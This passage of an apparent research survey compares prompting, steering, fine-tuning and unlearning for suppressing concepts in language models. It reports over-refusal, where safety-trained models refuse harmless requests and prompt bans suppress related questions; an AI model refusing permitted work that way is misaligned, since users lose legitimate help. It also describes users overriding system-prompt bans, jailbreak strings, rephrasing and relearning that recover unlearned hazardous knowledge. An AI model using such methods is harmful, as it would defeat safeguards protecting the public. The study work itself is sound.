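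*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that steering and prompting can nevertheless have the same effect locally. An attention head outputs an average of the values at earlier tokens, weighted by how much attention each gets. Suppose an existing token has weight 2 and value 3, and adding a word to the prompt would contribute weight 1 and value 9. Changing the existing token to weight 3 and value 5 has the same effect, because 3 = 2 + 1 and 3 × 5 = 2 × 3 + 1 × 9. The paper proves that a single steering vector can make this change if it can change the token's weight independently of its value.

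This is consistent with the theorem about unreachable states because it matches the output of only one head in one layer, with everything else fixed. The match also gets worse as the prompt gets longer or steering covers more tokens.

Zhu and Zhu tried steering only the last token of the prompt, or a handful of tokens starting there. On four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that steering every token gave. It could affect the format of a final answer even after long reasoning. We can't tell from their experiments whether some internal state carries the effect forward or whether the first few words influence the rest. If it is the words, a model could keep avoiding a topic with no lasting change to its representation of that topic.

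### Suppression scores on AxBench

AxBench is a benchmark that compares ways of controlling what a model writes about. Its concepts come from SAE features and include "terms related to apple trees". Wu and colleagues trained a steering vector w for each concept from 72 instructions, each with an ordinary answer y and an answer y_c that works the concept in. Let L be the average log-probability per token that the model gives an answer. Training tries to make both of these quantities large:

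Δ⁺ = β⁺ L(y_c) − L(y), with w added to the activations

Δ⁻ = β⁻ L(y) − L(y_c), with w projected out

It does so by minimising −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), so that adding the vector should make the model prefer the answer with apple trees and removing it should make the model prefer the ordinary answer. The weights β are at least 1 and grow when the unsteered model assigns a much lower probability to the answer it should prefer than to the other. During training, the projection removes only positive readings, so it doesn't change an activation that already points away from the concept.

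To test suppression, the researchers rewrote users' instructions to call for the concept, then steered with a negative multiple of w. The competing prompt, written by another model, told the model to avoid anything related to the concept. A language model judged the answers, and the final score is again the harmonic mean of avoidance, relevance and fluency. The table shows results at the better of two layers for the Gemma 2 models and at the only layer tested for Gemma 3.

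| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.397 | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Steering, trained on preferences | 1.205 | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Steering, trained to imitate answers | 1.211 | 1.154 | 0.912 | 0.940 |

Prompting worked best on every model. The preference objective helped only on the two larger models, and the choice of layer mattered more than the objective. At the worse layer, the same kind of vector scored 0.929 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.834 on Gemma 2 9B.

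The combined score makes it hard to tell how well steering suppressed a concept. An answer gets about 1.03 if it avoids the concept perfectly but scores 0.83 for both relevance and fluency, or if it is perfectly relevant and fluent but scores only 0.52 for avoidance. The lower scores for steering could therefore reflect worse writing, weaker suppression or both.

### When users try to override the ban

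The ranking changed when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. This test used 20 rules about style and format instead of AxBench topics.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban before the user's question | 0.774 | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Steering, better or only layer | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.734 |
| Steering, worse layer | 0.557 | 0.518 | – | – |

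The larger the model, the more easily users turned it away from its system prompt, while steering shows no such steady decline. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is more robust on all four models, but for the Gemma 2 models this is true only at the better layer. The two tests also used different kinds of ban, so the type of rule may account for part of the reversal. (In their tests with long contexts, steering only matched a ban placed after the question.)

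Software outside the conversation repeats the subtraction at every token, so nothing a user writes can switch it off. A written ban is part of the model's input, where the user's text can counteract it. This difference explains the robustness of steering without assuming that it suppresses the concept more deeply.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, ran roughly the reverse of this test by steering models *towards* a concept while the user's prompt told them to leave it out. The user's instruction overrode prompts promoting the concept most easily, and full-strength steering of every token least easily. A written prohibition is therefore often too weak to cancel a vector that steering keeps adding.

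The same study trained vectors that act on only a few tokens of the prompt, usually the first two and the last two. These better balanced resisting the prohibition with keeping the model useful, though steering every token was still the most robust. On Qwen2.5-32B, the few-token vectors scored 1.102 for bringing in a concept, against 1.060 for prompting and 0.982 for a comparable vector acting on every token. Like Zhu and Zhu's results, this suggests steering the whole answer is often unnecessary.

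Another approach is to build the control into the model from the start. An ordinary model has to infer from the text what kind of text it is continuing. If f is a feature such as the topic, its prediction for the next word x is in effect

p(x | text) = Σ p(x | text, f) p(f | text)

where the sum runs over the possible values of f. Whoever writes the text can influence the last term, the model's estimate of f. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained Mancelle-3B to receive the features through a separate channel that the text cannot change. The channel lists features that the next passage should contain or lack, from a vocabulary of 844.

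Castillo and colleagues searched for additions to the user's message that would remove the steered concept. Mancelle-3B kept 88–92% of its concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which the researchers steered by prompt, kept 26% and 19%. A Pythia model that they trained on the same steered conversations, with the instructions in its prompt, kept 73–85%, so the separate channel doesn't explain all of that gap. The channel made a larger difference against a stronger attack that optimised the model's numerical inputs directly. Mancelle-3B kept at least 81% under that attack, and the Pythia model kept 33–42%.

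Edits to Mancelle-3B's internal activations weakened its control about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. The researchers tested only promoting a concept. The channel can also mark a feature as absent, but they did not test whether that would keep the concept out of the answer or the activations.

### What steering costs

Stronger steering usually removes more of a concept, but it can also make the model worse at other tasks. Bao and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems. Gemma 2 9B solved 93.0% without steering, 88.6% with a prompt that asked it to include a concept, and about 67–68% with a steering vector applied to a few prompt tokens. With a vector applied to every token, it solved 4–9%. Some of the loss comes from having to fit an unrelated concept into a solution, but the prompt asked for that too and lowered accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points.

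Zhu and Zhu found a similar trade-off with duration. On OLMo 3 7B, steering more tokens gave slightly more control but further reduced general ability. Prompting worked well when they asked models to put the final answer to a maths problem in a box, as models tend to do anyway. It worked less well when they asked for a plain answer, and steering did better. Steering may therefore be most worth the loss of general ability when a ban, like the request for a plain answer, goes against what the model habitually does.

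Suppressing several features at once is riskier than suppressing one. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strong joint suppression produced empty placeholder text in 4 of 12 outputs, while suppressing a single feature with a disturbance of the same size did so in 1 of 90. The gap is uncertain with so few outputs, but it suggests that removing a whole concept cluster to make suppression more thorough could also make this failure more likely.

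Projection can damage a model even when applied at only one layer. When *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) projected out the direction for one class of text at layer 14, the model lost the other classes as well and became very poor at predicting ordinary text. A probe for the target class alone would have missed this damage and made the projection look completely successful.

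## Do fine-tuning and unlearning remove what a prompt leaves in place?

Fine-tuning and unlearning could in principle remove a concept permanently, because they change the weights, which store the model's knowledge. But most of the methods that researchers have examined closely act more like a prompt, making the knowledge harder to reach while leaving much of it in the weights. A few recent methods are much better at preventing researchers from recovering the knowledge.

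### Training a model around toxic language

The classic example of fine-tuning that hides a feature is a study of toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 Medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of continuations of the same text, here a harmless one y₊ and a toxic one y₋, and minimises

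−log σ(β log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)])

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, π_ref(y) is the original model's probability, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the harmless continuation more than the original model did.

Lee and colleagues then looked inside the feed-forward networks. Each of these consists of neurons, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. The network adds

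g(x · k₁)v₁ + g(x · k₂)v₂ + …

to the residual stream, where x is the incoming activation and g is a function that turns negative inputs into roughly zero. A neuron therefore contributes its value vector only when x points along its key. Some value vectors in GPT-2 make swear words and insults more likely.

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons hardly changed, and the cosine similarity between the old and new versions of every set of weights was above 0.99. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x, which then matched the toxic keys less well.

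Suppose, using invented numbers, that a toxic neuron has the key k = (3, −1) and that x is (2, 1), so x · k = 5. If training shifts x to (0.5, 1), the product drops to 0.5 and the neuron barely activates. Multiplying the key by ten brings the product back to 5. Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons in the trained model by ten, and the model's toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its score before training.

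The reversal shows that the neurons could still produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked by silencing them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They set chosen neurons in each pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activation levels and measured how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduced. Changing the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

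The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved away from toxicity and the others towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from toxicity, they reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. This could beat DPO because it leaves out the shifts towards toxicity.

The two studies reached different conclusions about which neurons matter, but both found that the value vectors barely changed. DPO may encourage this because its loss compares the new model with the original, which Lee and colleagues suspect spreads small changes over many weights. A model trained the same way to avoid knives would probably keep its features for knives too.

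### Three ways to make a model forget

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, whereas preference training targets its behaviour. An unlearning method starts with a forget set of texts the model should lose and a retain set it should keep. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without the forget set, but retraining a large model is usually too expensive. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the losses for three common methods.

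**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training in reverse. It minimises

L = E[log π(x)]

where x is a text from the forget set. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text, and it can wreck the model in the process.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) treats the forget set as rejected answers in DPO, with no preferred answers to go with them:

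L = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log[π(x)/π_ref(x)])]

This loss can't fall below zero. NPO's gradient pushes log π(x) down 2σ(β log[π(x)/π_ref(x)]) times as hard as gradient ascent does. At the start, π(x) equals π_ref(x), so the factor is 1. With β = 1, once the text is a tenth as likely as it was, the factor is 2 × 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.18, so the push weakens as the text becomes less likely.

**Representation misdirection** (RMU) works on activations:

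L = E[Σ |h(t) − c·u|²]

The sum runs over the tokens t of a text, u is a random direction and c sets its length. Training pushes the text's activations towards the same meaningless vector regardless of topic, which leaves later layers with little usable information.

None of these losses specifies where the model stores the knowledge. Gradient ascent and NPO reward any change that makes the texts unlikely, and RMU rewards any change that scrambles their activations, so a model can satisfy all three with its stored facts intact. RMU's effect can still look drastic. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with a forget set about dangerous biology and hacking. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose about 10,000-fold on that material and stayed the same on Wikipedia text.

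### Asking the question differently

Rephrasing the question is the easiest way to look for hidden knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and one other unlearning method on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and on their own biology dataset. Simply rewording the questions, or placing five worked examples before them, could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

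*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning works by shifting the model's focus away from the words in a question that lead to the target knowledge. Emphasising those words in the prompt recovered about twice as much of that knowledge as sampling varied answers to the original question.

Indirect questions often recover even more unlearned information. For example, a user might ask which language people speak in a forgotten author's birthplace, instead of asking where the author was born. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), questions that needed several steps of reasoning recovered more than direct ones in most of the models tested, for five unlearning methods including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

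A correct answer to any of these questions is good evidence that the model still has the knowledge, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a better question might have elicited it.

### Training the knowledge back in

A relearning test briefly trains the unlearned model and checks what returns, but it is hard to distinguish recovery from ordinary learning. *BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that scores 0.970 out of 1 on one version of TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, but performs worse after one pass of training on the forget set, the data it was meant to remove. That data contains the answers, so a model that no longer stored them would also get better at giving them.

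Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether models retain unlearned facts by splitting those facts into two parts. They trained the model on one part and tested it on the other. Because the facts in the second part couldn't be guessed from those in the first, any improvement must come from knowledge the model still had. For facts learned in pre-training, this method recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning. Their results also suggest that unlearning methods look more robust than they are when the facts were learned in a later round of fine-tuning, as in TOFU.

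Xiao and colleagues repeated this test on newer methods. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on four-option questions about hacking. It answered 57.6% of them correctly before unlearning, and guessing would give 25%.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share of the loss regained |
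|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward networks to give outputs at right angles to their original ones. CIR and MCU both change which directions in activation space the unlearning affects. Xiao and colleagues introduced MCU.

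The last column somewhat exaggerates what MCU adds. Without MCU, accuracy after unlearning was below the guessing rate, so part of the later rise was only a return to guessing. Final accuracy is the fairer comparison, and by that measure MCU improves on the previous row by 5.6 percentage points. The combination is still far more durable than RMU, and it barely lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge, from 65.1% to 64.7%, while RMU lowered it to 52.8%.

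Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by how activations vary. Across the texts in the forget set, a few directions account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor directions accounts for the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and relearning often undoes more than 90% of that change. In a simplified model of training, the share undone along direction k is about

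1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cσₖ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning undoes 95% of the change there. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes 3%. MCU therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss, which forces most of the unlearning into the minor ones.

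The formula describes how hard a change is to reverse, not whether the knowledge is gone. It implies that enough relearning would reverse even the minor changes. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that this wouldn't happen, because the training signals along those directions tend to cancel out. Their main tests cover only relearning, so a cleverly worded question might still extract more of the knowledge.

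*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain the target facts. A model that had never seen those facts should not be able to recover them this way. Doshi and Stickland restored almost all of the original performance by training on unrelated text.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied how fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge in networks where researchers can identify individual logical clauses in the weights. After erasing one clause, the researchers fine-tuned the network on others and compared the two changes to the weights. The second change was almost entirely parallel to the first, but in the opposite direction. This fits Xiao and colleagues' account, in which relearning reverses the unlearning without having to rebuild the knowledge.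 *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a theory of why related text has this effect, but it covers only knowledge that came from fine-tuning.

Unlearning is at least harder to undo than a prompt instruction. Deleting the instruction restores everything at once, whereas relearning requires access to the weights and some training.

### Looking for the knowledge in the weights

Researchers can also check the weights without prompting the model. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the value vectors of feed-forward neurons. Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. For one vector in Llama 2 7B, these include "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "Ministry". The paper calls such vectors "concept vectors", but "knowledge trace" is a clearer name here because they are part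 of the weights, while other concept vectors are computed from activations.

They found the traces in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, each of which has about 352,000 value vectors:

1. They discarded 30% of the vectors in each layer by a simple score, then had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed one concept.
2. They reviewed the best candidates by hand and kept 375.
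3. They added random noise to each of these vectors and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed a lot while its answers about five other concepts did not.

This left 285 traces. Hong and colleagues then applied existing unlearning methods to each concept and compared the model before and after. The table gives the results for Llama 2. Token overlap is the number of top tokens that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. The answer columns show, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the new answers match the wording of the old ones.

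| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The first three methods greatly changed the models' answers, but the traces still promoted nearly the same tokens. MEMIT, which directly edits the feed-forward weights in four layers, changed the traces somewhat more. Needle, a reference method, destroys the vector already known to hold the trace.

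Destroying the trace left about half of the similarity in the answers, so the model must store the rest of its knowledge of the concept elsewhere. Needle's good score on other concepts is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hong and colleagues kept only vectors that could be damaged without affecting other concepts. They also looked only at feed-forward layers and chose concepts with an easily located trace. An intact trace therefore shows that some of the knowledge survived, but it is unclear how much survives when the trace is destroyed.

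The traces are also involved when a user tricks an unlearned model into answering. On questions about ten concepts, the average activation of the traces was 2.50 in the original Llama 2 and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO. Adding a string of characters optimised to overcome refusals raised these to 4.02 and 2.92. Hong and colleagues conclude that such attacks get round unlearning by reactivating the traces. However, the attack added about 1.5 in both models, so it raises activation generally rather than specifically undoing the unlearning. The increase was still enough to take the unlearned model above the original model's level without the attack. An attack in a less widely spoken language lowered the activations, possibly because the model stores some of the same knowledge separately for other languages.

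Ataee and Triantafillou measured the weights in another way. For each weight θᵢ, they averaged the squared slope of the prediction loss over a set of texts C:

Fᵢ = (1/|C|) Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

A large value means that changing the weight a little would strongly affect how well the model predicts those texts. They then measured how much the whole list of values changed during unlearning. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed it by 7% for the hazardous texts and 0.2% for general text. Three of the twelve methods they tested changed it by less than 0.1% for the hazardous texts.

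RMU noticeably changed the model's sensitivity in this test but left the knowledge traces almost untouched in Hong and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models and forget sets, but their results are compatible because RMU can scramble the activations that reach a trace without altering the trace itself. As Ataee and Triantafillou say, a large shift is evidence that the model has changed, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

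### Does ERUF erase a representation?

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, set out to do more than change a model's answers. Their method, ERUF, tries to weaken the model's internal representation of a person or band, such as Taylor Swift. (The first version, from January 2026, called it KIF and claimed "true erasure".) It combines steering with fine-tuning:

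1. Compute a concept vector d for the subject from the model's activations.
2. While the model runs, project out d whenever an activation points unusually far along it.
3. Each time this happens, save a refusal as the preferred answer and the model's original factual answer as the rejected one.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs with DPO and several extra penalties, then switch the projection off.

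Two metrics measure whether the method has worked. The subject mention rate is the share of prompts in which the model names the subject. EL10 is the probability that the model gives the subject's name early in its answer. EL10 is reported as a ratio to its value before unlearning. If the mention rate is at most 5%, a ratio below 1 counts as true erasure and a ratio above 1 as obfuscation, meaning that the model still recognises the subject but doesn't name it.

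By these standards, ERUF erased its subjects from Llama 8B, with no mentions and a ratio of 0.066, and from Mistral 7B, with a ratio of 0.020. It only obfuscated them in Llama 3B, with a ratio of 3.06, and Qwen 8B, with a ratio of 11.03. In the 3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the subject's name still appeared in 13% of answers.

EL10 is a poor basis for the word "erasure". It is a probability over output words, and blocking a name in the last few layers would lower it without touching anything earlier. The threshold is also lenient, since a name that kept 90% of its former probability would pass. And one of the penalties in the fine-tuning is

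−log(1 − Σ p(v))

where the sum is the total probability of the tokens in the subject's name, so the training directly pushes down much the same quantity that EL10 measures. Without this penalty, the ratio for Llama 8B rose from 0.066 to 1.275, enough to change the verdict from erasure to obfuscation.

Mahmood and colleagues also measured how well direction d separates the activations for prompts about the subject from those for other prompts, in units of the spread within each group. They varied how readily the projection switches on during step 2 and used two random seeds for each setting.

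| Setting | EL10 ratio | Separation before | Separation after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.062 | 0.817 | 0.595 | Erasure |
| Default | 0.057 | 0.819 | 0.672 | Erasure |
| Aggressive | 14.92 | 0.819 | 0.470 | Obfuscation |
| Aggressive | 4.27 | 0.819 | 0.672 | Obfuscation |

In the "erased" models, the activations kept 73–82% of their original separation. The model with the least separation was classified as a case of obfuscation. EL10 evidently doesn't track how strongly the activations represent the subject, at least along this direction.

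ERUF's results on harder prompts are more persuasive. When a prompt used only an alias, Llama 8B revealed something about the subject in 22% of cases, down from 89% before unlearning. When a prompt asked for an answer in another language, the rate fell from 84% to 33%. Unlearning also moved the activations 5.9 times as far on prompts about the forgotten subjects as on unrelated ones, although their average cosine similarity with the original activations was still about 0.96.

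On TOFU, the method scored 0.99 for forgetting, where 1 means that a statistical test cannot distinguish its outputs from those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. This is an excellent result for outputs, but TOFU tests fine-tuned facts, which may make an unlearning method look more effective than it is. Mahmood and colleagues report no relearning test, which would be the most informative next step.

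The evidence indicates that ERUF weakens access to a subject in some models and changes the subject's representation more than it changes those of unrelated subjects. It doesn't establish that ERUF erases the subject, and the revised paper no longer claims complete deletion.

### Using a prompt as unlearning

If unlearning often hides knowledge, a prompt might do the same with much less effort. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* with a short instruction telling the model to answer as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. They asked it 300 questions about the books and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 0 to 5 for apparent familiarity with them.

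The instruction halved Llama 2 7B's score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction better. Llama 2 13B with the prompt did better than the 7B model after those 20 steps, and GPT-4 with the prompt did better than every Llama 2 model, fine-tuned or not. These comparisons use different models, so they don't show that prompting would beat fine-tuning on the same model.

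The prompt could also disrupt unrelated tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 7B scored 57.7% normally, 55.7% after 120 steps of fine-tuning and 18.9% with the Harry Potter prompt. The last score is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the prompt probably disrupted how the model handled the questions rather than its common sense. Removing the prompt would restore the normal score.

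On TOFU, a one-line instruction did not change the model's answers. Thaker and colleagues then tested filters that check each answer before the user sees it. With GPT-4 as the filter, the system withheld 95% of answers about the forgotten authors on the smallest forget set and let through 99.8% of the others. A keyword search for the authors' names classified every answer correctly. Because a keyword search removes nothing from the model, a perfect score on these questions isn't evidence of removal.

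Thaker and colleagues distinguish their approach from in-context unlearning, which originally meant putting labelled examples in the prompt to change how a model classifies text. Pan and Wang use the term more broadly for their system of written refusal rules. Their system refused 93–97% of the hazardous questions in WMDP and wrongly refused about 3% of general-knowledge questions. A simpler guardrail prompt refused 33–76% of the hazardous questions and 15–28% of the general ones.

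One version of Pan and Wang's system puts the rules in the system prompt and handles everything in a single call. The model judges whether the question matches a rule and also drafts an answer as if there were no rules. If it finds a match, software replaces the draft with a refusal. They chose this design because the model did worse when it had to decide first and then act on its decision. The user sees only the refusal, but the model may have written the forbidden answer in full.

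### When hiding is enough

Thaker and colleagues argue that hiding knowledge without removing it is sometimes enough. If people can reach a model only through a company's interface, they see only its outputs, and a filter can protect those as well as retraining can. If an older version of the weights is already public, people can still use it after the new version has undergone unlearning. Fine-tuning has also proved brittle, so the choice is often between two imperfect ways of hiding knowledge.

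This defence assumes that users may be curious but won't attack the system. It also fails once anyone can download the weights, because the download doesn't include the company's prompts and filters. Of these options, only unlearning still affects the downloaded model, and a little fine-tuning undoes a method like RMU. A prompt also couldn't satisfy a legal duty to delete personal data if the law required the weights to match those of a model that had never seen the data.

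Removing a concept from a model would usually be a mistake when the goal is only to limit style or topic. GPT-5.5 needs a representation of goblins to follow its instruction about them. Users can delete that instruction, and Pan and Wang's rules are just as easy to withdraw. Operators can also add those rules in any order with the same result, whereas repeated rounds of unlearning by fine-tuning can interfere with one another.

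Some applications need the model to regain the knowledge it was made to forget. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) made models forget between 10% and 50% of a body of knowledge so that they could play beginners, then taught it to them again, in one version through conversations with a coach. The models' answers improved but never returned to their original level, and the shortfall was larger for models that had forgotten 30% or more. A prompt telling the model to act like a beginner might produce a less convincing student, but its designers could delete the prompt afterward without having to restore any knowledge.

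## Does suppression distort nearby concepts?

Suppressing a concept could make a model mention related concepts more or less often. A model told to describe a kitchen without knives might write more about chopping and cutting boards, so that its answer drifts towards the forbidden concept. Or it might also leave out forks and spoons, which the instruction didn't forbid. Unlearning knives could even damage what the model knows about forks.

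### Drift towards the forbidden concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested for drift by measuring how close in meaning each of Llama-3.1-8B's answers was to the forbidden concept.

| Prompt | Answers scored | Average similarity | Answers naming the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 408 | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| "Include white bear" | 408 | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| Direct prohibition | 375 | 0.284 | 0% |
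| Indirect prohibition | 380 | 0.282 | 0% |
| Unrelated prohibition ("Do not mention flowers") | 408 | 0.299 | 12.3% |

On matched tasks, the rise under the direct prohibition was 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021), a tenth of the rise under "include". The effect size d (the average difference divided by the spread of the differences) was 0.23. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the answer written under the prohibition is the closer one in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% if the prohibition had no effect.

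The bottom row of the table fits poorly with the idea that a suppressed concept leaks into the answer. The answers were closer to the white bear when the model was told to avoid flowers than when it was told to avoid the white bear. Taken at face value, this means that any prohibition produces drift, perhaps because an extra instruction makes the model keep more closely to its task.

But the rows may not be comparable, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that named the concept despite a prohibition. Of the 408 answers under the direct prohibition, 33 are missing from the table. If all 33 were dropped for that reason, the prohibition reduced naming only from 10.0% to about 8%, and the zeros in the table come from the exclusion rather than the prohibition.

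The exclusion also affects the similarity scores, because the other rows still contain answers that name the concept. If such answers score 0.2 higher than the rest, removing them would lower the flowers average to 0.299 − 0.123 × 0.2 = 0.274 and the no-mention average to 0.255, leaving the direct prohibition highest at 0.284. The direct prohibition would score above the flowers prohibition for any gap larger than about 0.12. A gap that large is plausible, since answers under "include" average 0.12 above the no-mention level even though fewer than half of them name the concept. Dropping these answers from every row would show whether the drift is specific to the forbidden concept.

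Even then, merely mentioning white bears might shift the answers as much as prohibiting them. The indirect prohibition, which didn't name white bears, produced the same shift, but an answer that began by restating that instruction would contain "large white mammal" and so score as closer to the concept.

Drift also doesn't require the concept to stay active. Suppose a model describing the Arctic is about to name an animal, with probabilities of 40% for a polar bear, 30% for a seal, 20% for a fox and 10% for a gull. A filter that blocks the bear rescales the other three to 50%, 33% and 17%. The model then names these animals more often, although nothing inside it has changed.

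The drift was largest for concepts such as "knife", "password" and "self-harm". When "self-harm" was the forbidden concept, the answers often shifted to crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. A careful human writer covering the same subject without the term would probably do the same.

### A ban on thinking, applied to words

Some of the four sentences that Gemma 3 27B miscopied under "don't think" show a model avoiding more than the forbidden word. Three of them are:

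| Forbidden thought | Original | Gemma's version |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | "covered with snow" | "covered with white" |
| Plastic | "wrapped in bubble wrap" | "wrapped in cushioning air pockets" |
| Bread | "Fresh bread was baking in the oven." | "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." |

In the snow sentence, Gemma replaced only the word "snow". The plastic sentence never contained the word "plastic", so Gemma replaced a related word. In the bread sentence, it replaced nearly all the bread-related words. "Fresh loaves were baking in the oven" would have satisfied a ban on the word "bread", but Gemma also dropped "fresh", "baking" and "oven".

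Gemma avoided these words even though the prompt restricted only its thoughts and explicitly asked it to copy the original text. One explanation is that a model can't read "Fresh bread was baking" without representing bread, but it can control what it writes. It would then treat a ban on a thought as a ban on expressing it, with no obvious limit on which words count as expressing it.

The rewritten sentences still describe what they avoid naming. "Warm material" in a "heated compartment" is recognisably something baking, so Gemma apparently avoided a whole cluster of words while still representing the cluster. These are only a few sentences from one model, and the task put two instructions in conflict, which most bans don't do.

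### How four methods affect related facts

Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, compared prompting, steering, fine-tuning and unlearning on the same test. They made two Llama models suppress 100 subjects, one at a time, and asked about each subject and its neighbours. For the actor Jackie Chan, a question about a neighbour might be who directed one of his films. The scores, out of 100, reflect how much of the expected answer the model gives.

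| Method | Llama 3 8B: subject | Llama 3 8B: neighbours | Llama 3.1 8B: subject | Llama 3.1 8B: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 67.9 | 79.7 |
| Prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Steering | 34.8 | 42.6 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning to refuse | 33.1 | 67.4 | 14.8 | 31.3 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 36.9 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 22.5 | 66.0 |
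| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 | 19.8 | 64.7 |

The prompt suppressed the subject most thoroughly in both models, but it also greatly lowered the neighbours' scores. On Llama 3.1, the neighbours lost 60 points and the subject lost 56. Steering was about equally unselective on Llama 3, where the neighbours lost 48 points and the subject lost 45. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered the neighbours' scores much less, partly because they suppressed the subject less. Consistency-aware editing, which Han and colleagues introduced, changes a few layers' weights so that the model answers "unknown" to many differently worded questions about the subject. It came closest to the prompt's effect on the subject while keeping most of the neighbours' scores.

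The prompt didn't change the weights, so it can't have damaged the model's knowledge of the neighbours. The model was probably refusing or evading questions it could have answered, since its scores depended on the question format. On Llama 3.1, the prompt reduced the neighbours' scores to 6.1 on direct questions but only to 32.6 on fill-in-the-blank items, which are harder to refuse. Fine-tuning Llama 3 to refuse produced a similar pattern for the subject itself, with scores of 13.4 on questions and 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank items.

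The prompt also hurt performance well beyond the neighbouring concepts. Llama 3.1's score fell from 55.3 to 36.8 on general trivia and from 45.2 to 27.0 on a reasoning test. Llama 3, which is the same size, lost only about five points on the trivia and three on the reasoning test, so how far the effect spreads depends heavily on the model.

Safety training can cause the same kind of over-avoidance. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes models that become stricter about harmful requests and then refuse harmless ones with similar wording, such as "How to kill a python process".

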